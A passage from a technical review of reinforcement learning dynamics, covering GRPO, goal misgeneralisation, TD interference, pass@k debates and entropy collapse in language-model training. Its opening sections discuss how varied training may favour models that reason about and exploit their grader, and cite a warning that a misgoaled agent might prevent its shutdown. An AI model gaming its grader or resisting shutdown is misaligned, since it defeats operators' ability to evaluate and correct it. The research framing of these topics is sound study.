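Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some of a model's traits more common. The researchers verified it in experiments with different training pipelines and models. *Physics of RL*, a post that reasons from a toy model, hypothesises that more varied training is one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

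A formula from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps to show why this could happen. Under GRPO, a behaviour that appears in a fraction $\pi$ of the model's attempts, with an average advantage $\bar A$ over the alternatives, gains log-weight in each batch of

$$\Delta\theta=\kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar A$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training method. A behaviour therefore spreads faster if it is already common or well rewarded. The Beam team found that these two quantities together predicted changes during training better than the starting frequency alone.

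Suppose a model trains equally on $N$ environments. In each one, a habit specific to that environment appears in 10% of attempts, and reasoning about the grader appears in 0.1%. Both earn the same reward. Each specific habit gains weight in only one batch out of $N$, whereas reasoning about the grader gains weight in every batch. Reasoning about the grader therefore grows faster once $N$ exceeds 10/0.1, or 100. If it started ten times rarer, the threshold would be 1,000 environments. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety can also compensate for a behaviour being rare at first.

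The calculation assumes that reasoning about the grader is a single behaviour, so that success in one environment strengthens it in all the others. But a network might learn a separate trick for each grader, in which case variety would give no such advantage. The o3 results fit the hypothesis but can't confirm it, because the later versions had more training. A direct test would vary the number of environments while keeping the amount of training the same.

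If the hypothesis is right, it complicates the usual advice to train on more varied environments. The right kind of variety taught the CoinRun agents to go for the coin, but variety could also favour a model that works out what each grader rewards.

### Does an agent have a goal at all?

Describing agents as having goals is contested, partly because the same behaviour can fit many goals. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the end wall or just moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. But its critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall. The agent's behaviour therefore suggested a goal of moving right, while its critic's values suggested a goal of reaching the wall, and neither goal was the coin.

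Their formal definition compares how probable a policy's path is for something that pursues a goal with how probable it is for an arbitrary fixed rule. In a small grid world, this gave a probability above 0.999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was goal-directed, and a probability of 0.07 for an agent that had lost its skill. The result depends on which goals and rules the researcher considers plausible beforehand, and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

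*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) suggests that researchers would make better progress by describing language models in terms closer to how training works. One such term is "cognitive pattern", which means a computation inside the model that influences its actions, often only in certain contexts. Researchers can then say that the CoinRun agent has a pattern that makes it move right, and they don't need to decide whether it wants to.

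Many of the predictions still hold after this change. If two features always occur together in training, the reward can't determine which one will guide behaviour when they no longer occur together. Separating them in a small share of training levels can change the result. Brown and Young's scores summarise choices without assuming that anything inside the network represents a goal, and the Beam formula uses only frequencies and rewards. The gap in the o3 experiment is a difference between two measured rates, although explaining it still involves the model's beliefs.

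A prediction that an agent will find new ways to achieve something depends on the agent having a goal. Langosco and colleagues warn that a highly advanced agent with the wrong goal might stop its operators from shutting it down. To do this, the agent would have to find actions that serve its goal in new circumstances, rather than repeat a habit. The maze agents come a little closer to this than the CoinRun agents, because they had to find a different route to the same corner in each new maze.

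## Whether the three problems can be separated

Sorting failures into representation, optimisation and generalisation assumes that each failure has one main cause. To check this for a particular agent, a researcher would have to change one factor, such as network size, and hold the other two fixed.

### What separation would require

The three problems can almost be separated in supervised learning, because the training set stays the same. A researcher can switch to a larger network or a better optimiser and compare the losses on the same examples. The result can still be ambiguous. *Expressivity, Trainability, and Generalization in Machine Learning* says it is hard to tell whether a neural network lacks capacity or just hasn't been trained enough.

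In reinforcement learning the data change too. Let $S$ be an agent's score on new levels, $o$ a training setting such as the step size, and $D$ some measure of the data, such as the share of successful episodes. The agent collects its own data, so $D$ depends on $o$, and a small change in the setting has two effects:

$$\frac{dS}{do}=\frac{\partial S}{\partial o}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial D}\,\frac{dD}{do}$$

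Changing a setting affects both what the agent learns from the same data and which data it collects. Comparing two ordinary training runs measures only the sum of these two effects.

Training both agents on the same recorded data removes the extra term but creates a new difficulty. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) cites a 2019 finding by Rishabh Agarwal and others that a DQN agent does much worse when it learns from another DQN agent's lifetime of experience. This is probably because the agent can't test its mistaken estimates by acting on them.

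### Interference between updates

Bengio and colleagues studied how bootstrapping affects generalisation. They measured interference by how much an update for one example changes the loss on another. If $J_A$ and $J_B$ are the losses on two examples, a gradient step of size $\alpha$ on $B$ changes the loss on $A$ by about

$$-\alpha\,\nabla J_A\cdot\nabla J_B$$

The interference between $A$ and $B$ is the inner product $\nabla J_A\cdot\nabla J_B$. When it is positive, learning about $B$ also improves the prediction for $A$. When predictions are stored in a table, it is zero for any two different states.

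For value estimates, the interference also includes the product of the two TD errors. Neighbouring frames of a game look alike, so an update for one usually moves the other's value in the same direction. This helps only if both estimates are too low or both are too high. Suppose there are no rewards and no discount, and the estimates along a path are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The first five are all 1 below their targets, so raising one also moves its neighbours towards their current targets. If the estimates are instead 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the errors are just as large but alternate in sign, so an update that improves one estimate makes its neighbours worse.

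The researchers trained networks on a strong agent's recorded play in three Atari games. Some learned by regression towards the strong agent's values, and others by Q-learning. With regression, an update for one frame also reduced the error on frames up to about ten steps away. With Q-learning, this improvement was less than a tenth as large. Giving more weight to long returns, which reduces the reliance on bootstrapping, made the gradients of neighbouring frames more alike. The data were the same in each case, so this is good evidence that bootstrapping itself weakens generalisation between states, although the experiments didn't test generalisation to new levels.

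Bengio and colleagues did test new situations, training the same network designs as image classifiers and as agents. An agent first saw an 8-by-8-pixel window at the centre of an image, and could move the window or name the object until it was right or had taken 20 steps. Lower interference went with a smaller gap between training and test performance among classifiers, with a correlation above 0.9, but with a larger gap among value-learning agents with enough training images. When the researchers pooled training sets of different sizes, the agents' correlation was too weak to show a clear trend. Ordinary regression also gave a pattern similar to the agents', so some of the contrast may come from predicting numbers instead of categories.

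### What early targets teach a network

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for the weak interference. They split the error of a table of values into patterns across states. After training time $t$, the fraction of a pattern's error that remains is

$$e^{-(1-\gamma\lambda)t}$$

where $\lambda$ is close to 1 for patterns that hardly change from one state to the next, and negative for patterns that tend to flip sign.

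Suppose an agent alternates forever between two states, with a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 and 0 for leaving state 2. With $\gamma=0.99$, the states have values 50.25 and 49.75. The average of the two values has $\lambda=1$, and the difference has $\lambda=-1$. Starting from zero, TD learning reaches estimates of 0.71 and 0.28 at $t=1$, having learned 86% of the difference but only 1% of the average. Learning from complete returns reduces all errors at the same rate, and would give 31.8 and 31.4 at $t=1$.

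A network trained on such early estimates learns to tell states apart before it learns what they have in common. To measure the effect, Lyle and colleagues updated a network on one state at a time and recorded how the values of all other states changed. The rank of the resulting matrix is high if the network behaves like a lookup table and low if updates carry over between states. In Atari games with frequent rewards, DQN networks ended up with a higher rank than randomly initialised ones. The researchers also note that weak interference between states can make TD learning more stable.

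They then trained fresh networks to imitate finished PPO agents on Procgen, using only states those agents had visited. The copies did significantly better than the original agents on new levels in five games, including BigFish and Climber. A network's training history can therefore limit its generalisation even when its final policy is a good one to imitate. The experiment doesn't isolate bootstrapping as the cause, because the copies were also trained with fixed targets and an entropy term in their loss.

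### One network or two

Agents such as PPO often use one network for both the policy and the value function. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this harms generalisation. They show two levels of the Procgen game Ninja that begin with equivalent scenes and require the same first move. One level takes a standard agent 24 steps and the other 50. With a reward of 10 at the end and a discount of 0.99, the opening scenes would be worth about 7.9 and 6.1. The agent can't see the rest of the level, so it can predict these values only by recognising the level, for example by its background colour. The policy shares this feature, even though it is useless in new levels.

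Karl Cobbe and others found in 2020 that simply using separate networks for the policy and the values made training drastically worse, with no sign of progress on many tasks. Policy gradients are noisy, and in a shared network the value loss helps the policy to learn useful features. Raileanu and Fergus therefore had the policy network in their method, DAAC, also predict advantages, which depend less on how long the level is. The table compares DAAC with PPG, which separates the training of policy and values but still passes value information to the policy network. All agents trained on 200 levels of each of the 16 games, and PPO's score is 100 in each column.

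| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |

PPG performed better on the training levels and DAAC on new ones. The value loss helps optimisation and harms generalisation, so its effect isn't confined to one of the two problems. A version of DAAC whose policy network predicted values instead of advantages did worse on new levels, which suggests that DAAC's gain didn't come just from having two networks. The researchers say they have no firm theoretical explanation for why advantages work better.

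Separate networks can still affect each other through the data. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a critic influences the policy to collect data informative for the critic's objective.

### Making training harder

Jang's 2017 essay quotes Chiyuan Zhang's description of regularisation as "anything that makes training harder". Dropout, noise and data augmentation all interfere with the optimiser and often improve results on new data. Jang found this disturbing because making models easier to train could make them generalise less well.

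A stricter reward can have a similar effect. In *The RL Perceptron*, Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) analysed a simple network that makes a series of two-way decisions and receives a reward if enough of them are right. Requiring more correct decisions slows learning but makes the final policy more accurate. They found a similar trade-off in Pong and the Procgen game Bossfight.

Making training harder doesn't improve generalisation by itself. With a step size of zero, training is as hard as possible and the agent learns nothing. Optimisation and generalisation can also improve together. In Procgen, for example, training on more levels raised scores on both the training levels and new ones.

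### Jang's claim that generalisation comes first

Jang also argued in a 2017 essay for a link in the other direction, calling generalisation the key to trainability in reinforcement learning. An agent that can apply what it already knows about the world succeeds more often, so it gets more of the rare rewards it learns from.

*Just Ask for Generalization* (Jang, 2021) turns this into a method. Supervised learning can absorb huge and varied data sets, whereas reinforcement learning has to estimate how well each new policy performs. Even after 1,000 trials, an estimated success rate near 50% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, and a general-purpose robot might have millions of tasks. Jang therefore proposes using supervised learning to imitate many policies, good and bad, with each recording labelled by its outcome. The user then asks the model for the best outcome. Decision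 Transformer (2021) does this by predicting actions from the state and the return that followed.

In the tree of 20 left-or-right choices, the agent could label each random path with the branch where it ended. A network might learn from these labels how to reach any branch, including those the agent had never visited, so every episode would be useful. But someone would still have to specify which branch holds the reward. Asking for a return of 1 wouldn't help if no recorded path had earned that return.

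Conditioning a model on a high return can also lead it to choose actions that succeeded only by luck. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 5, and another gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every recorded episode with a return of 10 contains the second action, so a model conditioned on a return of 10 will choose it, although the first action's average reward is five times as high.

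Go is a counterexample to the broader claim that reinforcement learning needs prior knowledge. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* points out that AlphaZero, which started from random play, surpassed AlphaGo, which began by imitating humans. But self-play in Go always produces a winner, so AlphaZero never faced a long run of episodes without reward.

Language models fit the 2017 claim better. Jang (2026) argues that training on final answers alone began to work mainly because base models had become good enough to produce coherent reasoning. An algorithm that fails from a weak starting point may therefore succeed from a strong one. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a language model at intermediate points in its pre-training and found that it was effective very early, and that the choice of pre-training data mattered more than model size.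 These results give less support to the 2021 recipe, because reinforcement learning still did the final optimisation.

### Are these difficulties peculiar to reinforcement learning?

Researchers often attribute the difficulties of reinforcement learning to three features: the learner influences its own data, helps to set its own targets, and gets little information per episode. Each feature also occurs outside reinforcement learning, and some forms of reinforcement learning lack it.

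| Feature | Example outside reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning without it |
|---|---|---|
| Learner influences its data | A classifier that chooses which examples a person should label | Learning from a fixed log |
| Learner helps to set its targets | A generative adversarial network | Policy gradients with complete returns |
| Little information per episode | A cancer detector trained with one label for a whole tissue slide | A task with a reward for every decision |

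In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Each network's training signal depends on the other's current behaviour, so it keeps changing during training. Bengio's thesis has a closer parallel, a molecule-generating model that learns by bootstrapping, but it also uses a reward, so it could count as reinforcement learning.

The amount of information in the feedback varies between tasks. In the model of Patel and colleagues, an agent that makes one decision and learns only from penalties follows exactly the perceptron rule, a method of supervised learning. If the agent makes 12 decisions and gets a reward only when all are right, random guessing succeeds once in 4,096 episodes. The outcome of an episode then carries about 0.003 bits of information on average, whereas 12 labels would carry 12 bits. Igor Mordatch suggested that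 generative models are also hard to evaluate. Jang agreed, but estimated that reinforcement learning needs about 1,000 samples for a small, reliable improvement, while a generative model might need 32.

Removing one feature doesn't make the problem easy. An agent that learns from a fixed log can still need exponentially many samples, and a policy gradient agent in the tree still needs about a million episodes to get its first reward. The targets have the best evidence of mattering by themselves, because the Atari comparison kept the data fixed.

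Online Q-learning with rare rewards combines all three. A wrong estimate affects both the data the agent collects and the targets used to correct the estimate, and there are few rewards to expose the error. Each of these difficulties is fairly common in supervised learning, but they rarely occur there together.

The problem of hidden uncertainty that Ghosh and colleagues describe also arises outside reinforcement learning. It affects a classifier that may guess several times, but not an agent that makes only one decision.

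### When the division is useful

The three-way division is useful for diagnosis when a researcher can replace one part of an agent and see whether the failure disappears. If the same network can learn to imitate a good policy, its capacity to represent that policy isn't the problem. If a fresh network succeeds when trained on a failed agent's stored experience, as in the primacy bias experiments, the data were good enough and the failure came from the old network's training. If the network fails such a test, the result is less informative, because inadequate training could again be the cause.

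Without such tests, the labels mostly describe where a failure shows up. A low training score, which looks like an optimisation problem, could occur because updates don't carry over between similar states. The value loss during training could likewise cause a low score on new levels, which looks like a generalisation problem. Berseth's comparison of an agent's best episodes with its learned policy has the same limitation, because it doesn't distinguish lost plasticity from weak interference.

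Some failures can't be divided among causes. DAAC uses separate networks for policy and values, and adds advantage prediction. Separating the networks with no other change stopped agents from learning many Procgen tasks, while adding advantage prediction to a single shared network left its performance on new levels below DAAC's. DAAC needed both changes, so its improvement can't be divided into a share for each.

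## Which limit binds when language models are trained with reinforcement learning

Most of the agents described so far began with random behaviour. A language model begins reinforcement learning after pre-training, when it can already write plausible solutions to many mathematics problems, some of them correct. This makes reward much less rare, but it has led to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches the model anything new.

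### From a rare reward to a usable one

Training on verifiable rewards repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem in a batch.
2. An automatic check gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for that problem.
4. A policy gradient update makes the tokens of better-than-average answers more probable and those of the other answers less probable.

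For a group of answers with rewards $r_i$, average reward $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, GRPO computes the advantage of each answer as

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

If one answer in a group of 64 is correct, its advantage is +7.9 and each wrong answer's is −0.13. A single correct answer can therefore have a large effect, but the group must contain one. The table shows how often that happens.

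| Success rate per answer | 16 answers | 64 answers | 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 99.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5% |

Without pre-training, a model would almost never succeed. If it picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would write a particular ten-token answer on average once in $10^{50}$ attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call pre-training a double-edged sword because it makes exploration feasible but also confines it to answers that the base model would plausibly write, since most others are nonsense and earn no reward.

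If every answer in a group fails, the average reward is zero and so is every advantage. (In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The landscape is then flat, as with other rare rewards. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hardest problems therefore contribute nothing to the update, although they are the ones that would require the model to learn something new.

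*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a way off this plateau for one family of programming puzzles. The model had to write programs, in a language the researchers had invented, for an imaginary factory that sorts robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary training with GRPO made no progress.

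When the model received partial credit for each test case that a program passed, it learned a little but soon stopped improving and almost never wrote a fully correct program. The researchers then switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct, and then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The trained model has the same architecture as the base model, so the base model evidently had enough representational capacity for these puzzles but lacked a reward that it could reach.

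### Written reasoning as additional computation

A transformer, the network behind nearly all large language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If it must answer at once, it can perform only a limited number of sequential computations, which keeps it within the circuit class TC⁰. Written reasoning removes this limit because each new token gives the model another pass through the layers, and the model can use intermediate results stored in its earlier text.

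For example, a model that has to state the final output of the earlier four-gate circuit immediately must evaluate the whole chain of gates in one pass. If it first writes "gate 1 is 1, gate 2 is 0, gate 3 is 1, gate 4 is 0", it only has to evaluate one gate at a time.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made the gain exact in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). For slightly idealised transformers, the length of the reasoning determines what they can compute:

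| Length of the written reasoning | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| Proportional to the length of the input | Among other things, whatever a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise |
| Polynomial in the length of the input | Exactly the problems in P |

Zhiyuan Li and others proved in 2024 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can use $T$ steps of written reasoning to solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve.

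These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but they do not show that training finds them. Computational complexity also still limits what the models can solve, because reasoning of polynomial length cannot determine satisfiability for every 3-SAT formula unless P equals NP.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write longer reasoning and to use it better, although it doesn't add layers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) raised the limit on answer length during training from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens. The model learned more slowly at first but eventually performed better. This fits the theory, but the improvement may also have come from cutting off fewer answers before they were finished.

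### Does training add abilities?

Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model can't solve, or only makes correct answers more frequent. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is

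$$1-(1-p)^k$$

To estimate this with less noise, researchers sample $n\ge k$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the probability that $k$ answers drawn from the sample include a correct one:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom nk$$

With one correct answer out of four, the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and their trained versions on mathematics, and ran similar comparisons on programming and on problems with images. The trained models were better at small $k$, but the base models caught up and overtook them as $k$ grew. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

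| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

With repeated sampling, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities limit the trained model's. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions had a higher pass@k than its base model at every $k$ they tested.

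Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256. Suppose that it raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers the rate on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 across the two problems rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 61%.

### Longer and broader training

One reply is that the training runs were too short and too narrow. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and others at Nvidia published ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, with measures to keep its answers varied. They reported that it found solutions that the base model could not, especially on tasks where the base model did poorly.

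Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL models with far more samples, up to 16,384 per question on some tasks. Several of these researchers had also worked on ProRL. They compared the second version with its base model question by question:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models found a correct answer | 2,388 |
| Only the ProRL model did | 48 |
| Only the base model did | 175 |
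| Neither did | 793 |

Chance accounts for some of the changes, because a model that rarely solves a problem may or may not solve it in a given set of samples. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the 175 losses against 48 gains suggest that prolonged training also made some correct answers harder to find. The gains were real on a few tasks, including BoxNet, a planning task on which the first ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of samples shown.

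The same comparison shows how useful training can be even when it produces no new solutions. On a hard graph-colouring task, the ProRL model was right on its first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the base model. With 2,048 attempts per question, both models solved every question.

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) suggests one reason for the losses. Probabilities must add up to 1, so when an update makes the sampled correct answers more probable, correct answers that weren't sampled can become less probable. A correct answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16 samples, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. The team took a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps and continued training it with 512 samples per problem. Its mathematics scores rose again, whereas with 16 samples they fell. The training procedure therefore caused at least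 part of the plateau, although higher average scores don't show that the model recovered the lost solutions.

### Controlled tests of new and old strategies

Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial base model was pre-trained on, so it is hard to tell whether a solution is new to it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) avoided this problem by pre-training small models from scratch on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. It counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

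On problems of the same length as those in pre-training, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 improved by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, slightly beyond the pre-training range. The researchers call problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves its "edge of competence".

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled the strategies in the worked solutions they used to teach a model with 1.5 billion parameters an unfamiliar arithmetic, in which symbols such as "e7" stand for numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a calculation and others for its unknown starting value. In one set of solutions the reasoning always ran forwards from the start, in another it always ran backwards from the result, and a third set mixed the two at random.

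The forward, backward and mixed versions all initially solved about 80% of short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, accuracy levelled off at about 60% for the forward version and 50% for the backward version, but exceeded 95% for the mixed version, which had learned which strategy suited which problem. The single-strategy versions never learned the other strategy, although using it would have increased their reward.

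Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, show that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can explain both gains and losses in pass@k. Suppose a base model uses strategy A on 50% of attempts, B on 45% and C on 5%, and that A and C solve every training problem while B solves none. In their simplified model, training eliminates B and keeps the ratio between A and C. The success rate then rises from 5% to about 9% on a new problem that only C solves, and falls from 45% to zero on one that only B solves.

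Training Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems raised pass@1024 on one test and lowered it on another. On BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On AIME 2024, pass@1 rose but pass@1024 fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a programming test.

They also had a language model sort answers to 240 questions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This doesn't prove that those strategies were new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has about a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

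A teacher can supply strategies that the base model lacks. Cai and colleagues repeatedly looked for problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on written solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with GRPO. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain comes from combining written solutions with GRPO, so it doesn't show that reward alone can produce new strategies.

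### What pass@k can and cannot show

A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve any problem. A claim that a base model "can" or "can't" solve a problem is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. If 256 attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below about 1.2%, but it may not be zero.

A large $k$ also lets a model succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, they found sound reasoning for five of six such problems that the base model had solved. Guessing is less of a concern for programming problems, because a guessed program almost never passes every test.

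The average can also hide changes in which questions a model solves. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, two models each solved 12 questions, but only 10 were the same. Pass@k also does not describe the kind of solution a model has learned. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Their trained models generalised to larger sets of numbers and to expression structures that were not in the training data, which a score for solved problems would not reveal.

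The distinction between adding an ability and making an existing one more likely matters less in long tasks. Suppose a task has ten parts and a base model gets each right 10% of the time. The model will almost certainly solve any single part at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256), but it completes the whole task only once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the success rate on each part to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time. The base model could already do every part, but no practical amount of sampling would have got the whole task from it.

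In the small and medium-sized open models that researchers have tested, the evidence supports the claim that rewarding only the final answer mostly selects and improves strategies the model already has. This is narrower than the title of Yue and colleagues' paper might suggest. The clearest exception is Sun and colleagues' puzzles, on which models first needed partial credit. Companies' largest runs use far more compute, so these studies can't establish a limit for them.

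### Falling entropy

Training also tends to make a model's choices less varied. Researchers measure this variety by the entropy of the next-token probabilities $p_i$, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is zero when one token is certain. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes entropy collapse as a large fall to a very low level, and links this collapse to poorer calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches its accuracy less well.

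*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the cause as a feedback loop. Rewarding successful answers concentrates probability on them. The model then explores less, finds fewer new successes, and reinforces an even narrower set of answers. The first step doesn't always happen, because making a rare correct answer more common raises entropy at first. The loop starts once the rewarded answers are common.

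Training can favour one correct answer over another that earns the same reward. Suppose a model gives correct solution X a probability of 30%, correct solution Y 3%, and wrong answers 67%. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, the average reward is 0.33, so both solutions have an advantage of 0.67. The exact policy gradient multiplies this advantage by each solution's probability, so X's logit rises at a rate of 0.20 and Y's at only 0.02. X therefore becomes increasingly likely relative to Y.

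Several remedies slow the decline:

- **A higher sampling temperature** makes the model choose less probable tokens more often. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), this delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it.
- **Asymmetric clipping** loosens the limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so a looser limit mainly helps rare tokens.
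- **Smaller updates from successes** target the main cause. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* traces the collapse mostly to tokens with positive advantages and gives them a different weight.
- **Training for the best of several attempts** reduces the reward for perfecting problems that the model already solves. For a problem with a fixed success rate, the ReMax objective of Nishimori and colleagues is the same as the expected pass@k. With eight attempts, a small improvement counts about 7.5 times as much as usual at a success rate of 1%, and almost nothing at 90%. Other researchers have used similar objectives for language models.

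Lower entropy doesn't fully explain the drop in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Wu and colleagues found that in some models, next-token entropy rose during training while the final answers became less varied.

### Scaling curves

If optimisation is the limit, more compute or a better procedure should help. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how much. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and tracked its average success rate on 1,000 problems held out from the training set. The following curve describes the success rate $R$ after compute $C$:

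$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute that yields half of the total gain, and $B$ the steepness of the curve. If $R_0=0.2$, $A=0.6$, $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}000$ GPU-hours and $B=2$, the success rate is 0.4 after 2,000 hours, 0.52 after 4,000 and 0.58 after 8,000, and each further doubling of compute adds less than the one before.

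Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Three separate runs of their recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. Reinforcement learning was less predictable a few years earlier, when a different random seed could decide whether an agent learned at all.

The performance ceiling depended on the training procedure. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because the programs that generated answers and those that updated the model had been computing slightly different token probabilities. Larger batches and a different loss function also raised it. None of these changes altered the network's architecture, so the lower ceilings can't have been limits of representational capacity. Model size also mattered, as a much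 larger model surpassed the smaller one's final performance with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

These curves don't settle the dispute about new abilities, since they describe average success rather than pass@k. They are also less reliable away from the training problems. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The predictions were accurate for mathematics but less so for programming and planning. Over the first 200 steps, a straight line in the logarithm of compute fitted about as well as the curve with a ceiling, so a short run may not show whether performance is near a ceiling.

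*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute.

### Transfer to other tasks

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Tianzhe Chu and others compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples. In one task, a card game, the player combines four cards to reach a target number. The researchers changed a rule between training and testing, such as whether a king counts as 10 or 13. In both this game and a navigation task, models trained by reinforcement learning handled changed rules and images better than models trained on examples.

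Later results make the title look too general. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests outside mathematics and programming, one improved and the other got worse. Fine-tuning on examples usually caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, and the fine-tuned Gemma model got worse on every test outside its training domain. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the fine-tuned Qwen model beat the versions trained by reinforcement learning. The examples came from a larger Qwen model, so they probably suited the smaller Qwen model better than Gemma.

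In theory, reinforcement learning strengthens every successful strategy the model tries, in proportion to how often the model already uses it. Fine-tuning on an example strengthens only the strategy shown there, even if the model has another that works equally well. This difference helps to explain the general pattern.

Transfer also depends on what pre-training covered. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of their small models' pre-training data made up of simple problems with a particular kind of story, such as one about teachers and schools. When the share was 0% or 0.1%, reinforcement learning did not transfer reasoning skills to such stories. At 1%, it did, even on problems with 20 operations.

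Combining skills is harder than improving each one. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often solved more than 69% of the problems for each skill, but almost always failed when a problem required two together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most cases on problems that needed a different strategy. Sun and colleagues had more success with programs that simulate bouncing balls. Their models handled some new combinations of movements, but also struggled when the solution required a new idea.

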